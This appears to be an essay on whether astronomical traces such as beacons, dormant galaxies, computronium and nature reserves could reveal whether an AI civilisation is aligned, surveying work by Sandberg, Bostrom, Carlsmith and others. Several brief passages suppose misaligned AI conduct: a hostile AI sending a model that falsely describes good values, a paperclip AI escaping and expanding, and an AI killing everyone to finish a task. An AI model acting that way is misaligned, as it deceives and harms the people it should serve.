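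A beacon shows that its builders want someone to notice them, but it doesn't show why. They might be lonely, or want to warn others about a danger. A misaligned AI might want as many minds as possible to know its name. An AI that wanted only paperclips might also use a beacon as a means to that end, to tell rivals that a region was taken or to locate them from their replies.

Silence is no easier to interpret. Vidal and colleagues describe a game-theoretic argument that, if being discovered could mean destruction, the safest policy is to stay quiet and attack anyone who reveals their presence. Until someone else sent a signal, a civilisation that only stayed quiet would look the same from outside as one that was also willing to attack.

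Recipients could learn more from a message's content than from its existence. Clément Vidal has suggested sending something like a large language model, so that recipients could ask it questions for years instead of waiting for each reply to cross space. They could ask what its makers valued and check the answers for consistency. But a hostile AI could also send a model that described excellent values, and would have a strong incentive to.

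Some signals would be side effects. Vidal and colleagues discuss particle accelerators hundreds of times as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which could use the energy of 100 solar masses and give off neutrinos far more energetic than any people have produced. Nearly any AI might build one while it was still learning physics. An accelerator that kept running long after the useful physics had been learned would suggest an interest in knowledge for its own sake, which many people have and a misaligned AI could also have.

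### Waiting for a colder universe

An AI might leave a trace by doing very little for a very long time. Sandberg and colleagues propose that advanced civilisations may already have taken over large parts of space and be waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a hot summer.

The argument starts from the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is proportional to temperature. Keeping a computer colder than its surroundings takes extra energy, and the radiation that fills space is now at about 2.7 K. This radiation cools as the universe expands, and its temperature will level off at roughly 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K after about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then be enough for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as now. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that, with this gain, the mass of the Earth alone could power more computing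 than all the matter in the observable universe could today.

They also describe a more realistic stopping point. Below about 10⁻⁸ K, quantum effects cause more memory errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years. The gain from temperature alone would be a factor of roughly 270 million, which is far less than 10³⁰ but might still be worth waiting for. A civilisation of simulated people could pause itself and experience the wait as an instant.

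Sleeping civilisations would be hard to notice. Stars turn only about 0.07% of their mass into energy over their lifetimes, so putting them out would save little. Losing whole clouds of gas would matter more, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest looking for galaxies where something prevents matter from escaping, or for clusters more massive than cosmology predicts. A civilisation might also stop very heavy stars from forming, because they can collapse into black holes. Astronomers could then notice a shortage of bright blue stars. The civilisation would also have to leave machines on guard to prevent younger civilisations from using its resources.

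Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no reason to wait yet. A computer has to put the disorder from an erased bit somewhere, but that need not be the background radiation. The universe is full of things that aren't in balance with one another, such as hot stars and cold gas. An engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures and leave the disorder in the cold object, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how much more disorder the two objects can hold, not on the temperature of empty space, so the civilisation can do this now and lose nothing.

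Waiting would help only after the civilisation had taken control of all the matter it could reach and used up every such imbalance. Suppose all that matter is then at temperature T_R and has heat capacity C, while the background is at a lower temperature T. The number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C/(k ln 2)) · (T_R/T − 1 − ln(T_R/T)).

If the matter is at 30 K and the background at 3 K, the second bracket equals 6.7. If the civilisation waits until the background cools to 0.3 K, the bracket equals 94, so waiting multiplies the remaining computing by 14. Bennett and colleagues argue that the civilisation could still put off waiting by enclosing some of the background radiation in a box and using the box as another cold object, for as long as it had matter to build boxes.

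The reply by Bennett and colleagues seems right about the physics of erasing bits, and it makes quiet, dormant AIs much less likely. An AI that accepted its reasoning would have a reason to take even cold, inert matter as soon as possible. It would also have a reason to stop stars from radiating energy into space, since it couldn't recover that energy. However, Bennett and colleagues warn that both sides assume the background can absorb unlimited heat, and that a more realistic model might overturn both arguments.

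An AI's patience could still affect what an astronomer sees. Bennett and colleagues note that computing steps waste less energy when done slowly, just as a boat meets less resistance at low speed. An AI with plenty of hardware and limited fuel might run its computers slowly and glow faintly for a very long time. One that feared attack, or served people who wanted to live now, would run them faster.

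If waiting were worthwhile, it would serve many goals besides computation. Sandberg and colleagues based their argument on the energy needed for computing, but Bennett and colleagues point out that the same reasoning covers any activity that wastes energy through friction, including "galactic-scale art projects". A dormant galaxy could therefore belong to an artist, to an AI that wanted digits of pi, or to people who wanted their descendants to have as much life as possible.

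### Evidence of a goal and evidence of alignment

A trace can be very good evidence of one thing and poor evidence of another. By Bayes' rule, if A stands for an aligned AI, M for a misaligned one and E for the trace,

P(A | E)/P(M | E) = [P(E | A)/P(E | M)] × [P(A)/P(M)].

The trace changes the odds only through the first ratio on the right, which compares how often the two kinds of AI would produce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that aligned and misaligned AIs are equally common, and that 2% of the aligned ones and 1% of the misaligned ones would build a beacon. Seeing a beacon then raises the chance that its builder is aligned from 1/2 to 2/3. Suppose also that half of all AIs that want an audience would build one, but only one in 1,000 of the others would. Seeing a beacon then multiplies the odds that its builder wants an audience by 500.

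Gathering stars, building beacons and running computers slowly would be weak evidence of whether an AI is aligned, because people and misaligned AIs could have similar reasons for doing them. A galaxy full of steel paperclips would be stronger evidence. If one in 1,000 misaligned AIs would make one, but only one in a million aligned AIs would, finding such a galaxy would multiply the odds of misalignment by 1,000.

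It is harder to think of a trace that would be strong evidence of alignment. People can be fairly sure that they don't want a galaxy of paperclips without knowing exactly what they do want. A good future probably has to get many things right, and several of them, such as whether the inhabitants are free or happy, would be invisible from another galaxy. A long-lived star with green planets might be a home that people chose to preserve, or it might belong to an AI that values forests and stars and has got rid of the people.

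## Would an aligned civilisation fill space with computers?

One picture of a good future is green planets around long-lived stars. Many writers instead expect a region where nearly every star powers computers that run people as software. From a distance, that region might look much like one full of machines calculating pi. An aligned AI would produce whichever future people endorsed on reflection, so whether it would fill space with computers depends on what they value and how much matter that requires.

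### Lives per star

The case for computers is mostly about numbers. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that an average star could support about 10¹⁰ biological humans. He also used an estimate that a planet-sized computer could do 10⁴² operations a second with a star's resources. Simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the same star could run

10⁴²/10¹⁷ = 10²⁵

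simulated people. That is 100 times as many as all the biological humans who could live around the 10¹³ stars of the Virgo Supercluster, by Bostrom's figures. Someone who thinks that simulated lives can be as good as biological ones, and that twice as many good lives are twice as good, has a very strong reason to build the computers.

Much of this advantage comes from catching more light. The Earth intercepts about one part in 2 billion of the Sun's output, whereas the computer uses nearly all of it. Suppose biological people lived in a Dyson sphere of orbiting habitats. A human body uses about 100 watts, so if crops turn 1% of the light they receive into food, each person needs about 10,000 watts of light. The Sun could then feed about 4 × 10²² people. Bostrom's simulated people would outnumber them by about 260 to one, rather than 10¹⁵ to one. This rough estimate covers only food, but it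 suggests that people who cared a lot about having living bodies could keep them and still have an enormous population.

By the same arithmetic, each simulated person would use about 38 watts, while a living brain uses about 20. *Thoughts On Computronium* considers the possibility that natural selection has come close to the most efficient design. If so, an AI might do best to fill the universe with brain tissue, or even with human beings who enjoy their lives. But the Landauer limit leaves a lot of room for improvement. If a brain does 10¹⁷ operations a second and each one erases a bit, the least possible heat at body temperature is about 0.0003 watts, nearly 70,000 times less than a brain gives off.

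Designers could also choose what digital minds were like. *Digital minds are most of what matters* argues that they could have far more intense experiences than humans, along with more knowledge and better relationships, so most of the welfare in space would be theirs. This assumes that digital minds feel anything. If they didn't and nobody knew, filling the galaxy with them would be an existential catastrophe, according to *P-zombie universe*. A civilisation that was unsure might hedge by giving 1% of its stars to biological people. It would lose only 1% of its simulated lives, and a distant astronomer would hardly notice the difference.

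### A utopia made of computronium

Nate Soares, who helped devise the Bit Universe, ranks possible futures from "strong utopia" to "strong dystopia" in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*. Even his weak utopia has to be at least as good as covering our part of the universe with computronium that runs flourishing human civilisations. A future without computers would also qualify if it were just as good. But Soares thinks there is a decent chance that, if shown a near-best future, he would recognise computronium in it, perhaps as reversible computers wrapped around black holes, with minds having fun inside.

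He isn't sure how big those minds should be. A mind the size of a star might be wonderful, or it might prove a few more theorems but otherwise use energy less well than whole civilisations of smaller people who know one another. Either way, the builders would need computers, though they might connect them differently.

People who agreed to fill space with computers could still disagree about almost everything the computers ran. Some might want hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) describes a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. Someone who thinks a good life also needs friendship, knowledge and achievement would see this future as an almost total loss. Someone who thinks only pleasure counts would say the same of a future full of varied,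 striving people, because the computers running them could have produced much more pleasure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If four factors score 0.9 out of 1 and the fifth scores 0.1, the product is about 0.07. A region of computers running happy, free, identical people could have little value because it lacks diversity. A region of living bodies could also lack one of the factors, and an astronomer could not measure the missing factor in either region.

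### How much is enough?

The same essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion happy people live on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and the Earth is a natural paradise. Many people would call this close to ideal. But if value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

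On a linear view like this, people would have to use nearly everything, in whatever way produced the most value per unit of resources. That needn't involve computers. Moorhouse and MacAskill say the best arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. A linear view therefore supports expansion more firmly than computronium.

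People would have a reason to stop expanding early only if there were a fairly low ceiling on the difference that humanity itself could make. A small civilisation might then get close to that ceiling. In one illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill give common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, where the best feasible future is worth 1. A ceiling on the value of the whole universe wouldn't give people the same reason to stop. The universe is probably so large, with so many other civilisations, that humanity could add only a tiny fraction to the total, and over such a small range each extra galaxy would add about as much as the last.

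Some bounded views even count against expansion. Suppose good and bad things have separate limits, and one solar system of happy people gets halfway to the upper limit and one solar system of suffering gets halfway to the lower one. A civilisation that filled every star system it could reach with happy people, except for one that it filled with suffering by mistake, would achieve less than half of the possible value. People who held this view and already had one very good solar system would gain little from settling another and would risk a lot.

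Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt views that put a low ceiling on value. But whether an AI is aligned depends on what people would endorse, and they might knowingly choose a future that a linear view rates very low. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that a future with 1/100,000 of the best feasible value need not be barren. The present world without its pain might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

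### Other people's backyards

A theory that values only the total amount of pleasure would, if taken literally, justify dismantling living people, because their atoms could produce more pleasure as hedonium. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith points out that a paperclip maximiser ("Clippy") treats people the same way. He thinks decent people also give some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. They don't kill others to make better use of their matter, and they help them on their own terms when doing so takes little sacrifice.

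Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up in a peaceful alien civilisation that spends all its resources on paperclips. Nobody there suffers, but nobody is very happy either. He thinks the visitor should mostly leave the aliens alone, and perhaps escape to another planet, even if the visitor could take over their factories and make something better. An aligned civilisation that agreed would leave gaps in its territory wherever it found somebody else living. If wild animals also have a right to their territory, which Carlsmith leaves open, the gaps would include every planet with animals on it.

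This kind of respect protects only places that belong to someone. Carlsmith says distant galaxies aren't ours in any meaningful sense, and compares competition for them to a race between two countries to settle uninhabited land. He objects to invasion and murder, but those objections give no reason to leave an empty galaxy alone. If life is rare, a civilisation could respect every boundary and still surround nearly all the stars with computers.

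A good future could also contain strange objects because its society tolerates unusual hobbies. Carlsmith describes a group of kind, law-abiding people whose main hobby is making paperclips. A liberal society would let them do it in their own backyards, though it wouldn't let anyone torture digital minds there. If the group fairly acquired most of the galaxies and left everyone else ample room, he would consider the result a catastrophic waste, but a very different sort of wrong from killing people for their atoms. A few such enthusiasts could fill one galaxy among billions with paperclips without doing much to spoil an aligned future, so finding such a galaxy wouldn't prove that the AI in charge was misaligned.

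### Wilderness and trade

Other people want some empty places left alone for their own sake. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan propose that development should stop at one eighth of the solar system. They argue that this would still leave plenty to use, since an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the Earth's estimated reserves of iron ore. The limit would also give some warning, because an economy that has used an eighth of its resources needs only three more doublings to use them all. Scientific American's *How Wild Should We Let the Solar System Be?* mentions Valles Marineris, the giant canyon on Mars, as a place that might stay off-limits permanently, but reports that Elvis and Milligan mean their rule to be flexible.

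Some environmentalists might want most of the reachable universe left untouched. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention views on which the only good outcome might be to keep most of it as "an eternal nature preserve", and others on which preserving a barren rock wastes the chance to turn it into a planet of flourishing lives.

People with different views could divide up the territory. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, most people would be content with a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the smaller group takes all the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests a similar deal in which environmentalists keep the Earth. Such deals would make an aligned future look more like a future full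 of computers, because people who care about living bodies and wild places would give up distant galaxies they had little use for.

*Stratified Utopia* develops this idea into a series of shells. Near the Earth, people drive cars, hold parties and look after sacred sites. Further out they have mechanical bodies, and beyond that they live in simulations. The outermost shells may contain matter optimised for values that nobody today would recognise. The essay puts the chance of something like this at about 5%, based on four conditions with probabilities of 75%, 50%, 45% and 30%. An alternative is to split by time, with ordinary life everywhere for a million years and computers afterwards. The essay argues for shells because, with a split in time, someone would eventually arrive to convert people's descendants into hedonium.

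A reader commenting on *Stratified Utopia* objected that some ideals can't share a universe, since one person may see wild nature as a hell of suffering while another sees life in a fully managed environment as torture. The author replied that people who want to abolish suffering in nature usually care about the total amount, so they would care much more about distant galaxies than about Earth. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* also uses a conflict between deep ecologists and animal welfarists to show that both sides can do better by compromising than by fighting for total control. But Forethought expects much smaller gains between groups that both want as many resources as possible, so someone who wanted every galaxy wild and someone who wanted every galaxy full of happy minds would have little to offer each other.

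Trade with a misaligned AI could blur the physical difference further. A commenter on Soares's essay imagined a deal with a civilisation that wanted molecular squiggles. People would build their computers in the shape of the squiggles it wanted, and it would adjust its programs so that they were joyful and conscious. Both regions would then contain squiggle-shaped computers running happy minds, so nobody could tell the regions apart by the shape of their hardware.

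### Asking permission

An AI that follows instructions might hardly expand at all, because people might not tell it to. In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, an AI called Democretus governs the solar system and will shut down if 51% of people want it to. It could easily fill space with probes and turn all the matter they reach into simulated happy people. It holds back because people's wishes may change, and it plans to keep parts of the universe as preserves. It has only just started building its first starships, which will carry living crews. Then a careless loner creates an AI whose goal is to make paperclips. That AI escapes, surrounds a star with a Dyson swarm and sends out probes at 99% of light speed. When Democretus discovers this, it also starts expanding as fast as it can. The story is fiction, but it shows how a rival AI could end restraint that people had freely chosen.

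A need for permission could slow an AI down even if people always said yes. Here is a simple model, which doesn't come from any of the works discussed here. An AI spreads outwards in hops of h light years at a fraction v of light speed, and asks people on Earth before each hop. At a distance of r light years, the question and the answer take 2r years. The number of years it needs to reach a distance R is therefore about

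R/v + R²/h.

With hops of 10 light years, travelling 50,000 light years takes about 250 million years, nearly all of which the AI spends waiting for replies. With hops of 10 million light years, travelling a billion light years takes about 100 billion years, even ignoring the expansion of the universe. People could avoid the delay by giving permission in advance to settle any lifeless system. If they insisted on deciding each case themselves, their civilisation would stay small for a very long time.

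### How large the exceptions would be

An aligned civilisation that makes exceptions for people, animals or wilderness might look very different from one that uses everything, or almost the same. The table assumes the civilisation can reach 20 billion galaxies and would capture all their starlight if it made no exceptions.

| What the civilisation leaves alone | How much that is | What a distant astronomer might notice |
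|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on the Earth | One part in 2 billion of one star's light | Nothing |
| The solar system | One star in 10¹¹ of a galaxy | Nothing |
| The Milky Way | One galaxy in 20 billion | One ordinary galaxy among altered ones |
| A tenth of all galaxies | 2 billion galaxies | Ordinary galaxies throughout the region |
| Seven eighths of the stars in every galaxy | 87.5% of all the starlight | Galaxies that still shine but give off extra heat |

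Astronomers could easily see reserves that made up a tenth of all galaxies, but might at first mistake them for galaxies that the civilisation hadn't yet reached or had only just started to change. That explanation would be much less plausible for a galaxy that still looked natural long after all its neighbours had changed.

A civilisation that applied Elvis and Milligan's rule to the stars of a galaxy would be harder to spot. Its waste heat would be about 12.5% of the galaxy's starlight, which Curtis and colleagues could have detected in an old, quiet galaxy but not in a spiral like the Milky Way.

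Sparing a solar system can lose an AI many more stars than that system contains if it delays the AI's expansion. Each year's delay puts another three or four galaxies out of reach. If each galaxy has 10¹¹ stars, a one-second delay loses around 10,000 stars. A paperclip maximiser with a slight concern for humanity might give up one solar system but not 10,000, so it might still dismantle the Earth if that let its first probes leave a second earlier. It would not have this reason to dismantle the Earth if it could build the probes just as quickly from Mercury.

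An aligned civilisation with linear values would lose the same number of stars by waiting, but might have more reason to wait. Bostrom calculates that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

### Whether restraint would identify an aligned AI

*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, says that a rogue AI colonising the universe would be "just as visible" as its makers doing so. This is plausible if both want to use everything. Misaligned AIs could also have reasons for restraint, so a region full of reserves would not necessarily be the work of an aligned AI.

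| | Uses nearly everything | Leaves most of space alone |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | People want as many good lives as possible | People value wilderness, or never give permission to expand |
| Misaligned AI | It wants ever more digits of pi | It has a small task that it can finish, or fears that its copies would rebel |

A misaligned AI might kill everyone to stop them interfering with a small task, then finish the task and switch itself off, leaving the rest of the galaxy wild. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) argues more generally that AIs may on the whole have no incentive to colonise entire galaxies, because extra material resources bring them smaller and smaller benefits. This could be true of an AI whatever its attitude to people, provided its goal didn't require expansion.

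An observer might learn more from the location of the reserves than from their size. If an AI used every lifeless system and spared every planet with animals, it would probably have some reason to protect life. It might care about the animals, but it might also want to study evolution, or fear punishment by a stronger civilisation that cared about them. Even real concern for animals wouldn't show that people would endorse the rest of its goals.

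A misaligned AI could spare humanity for similar reasons. It might care about people slightly, or keep a bargain it made when it still needed their help. Suppose it left them the Milky Way and filled the other galaxies with machines that calculated pi. In Forethought's example, people also keep the Milky Way, but the other galaxies are full of happy minds. If those minds were simulated on the same kind of computers, an astronomer would see one ordinary galaxy surrounded by some 20 billion others that gave off the same heat in both cases.
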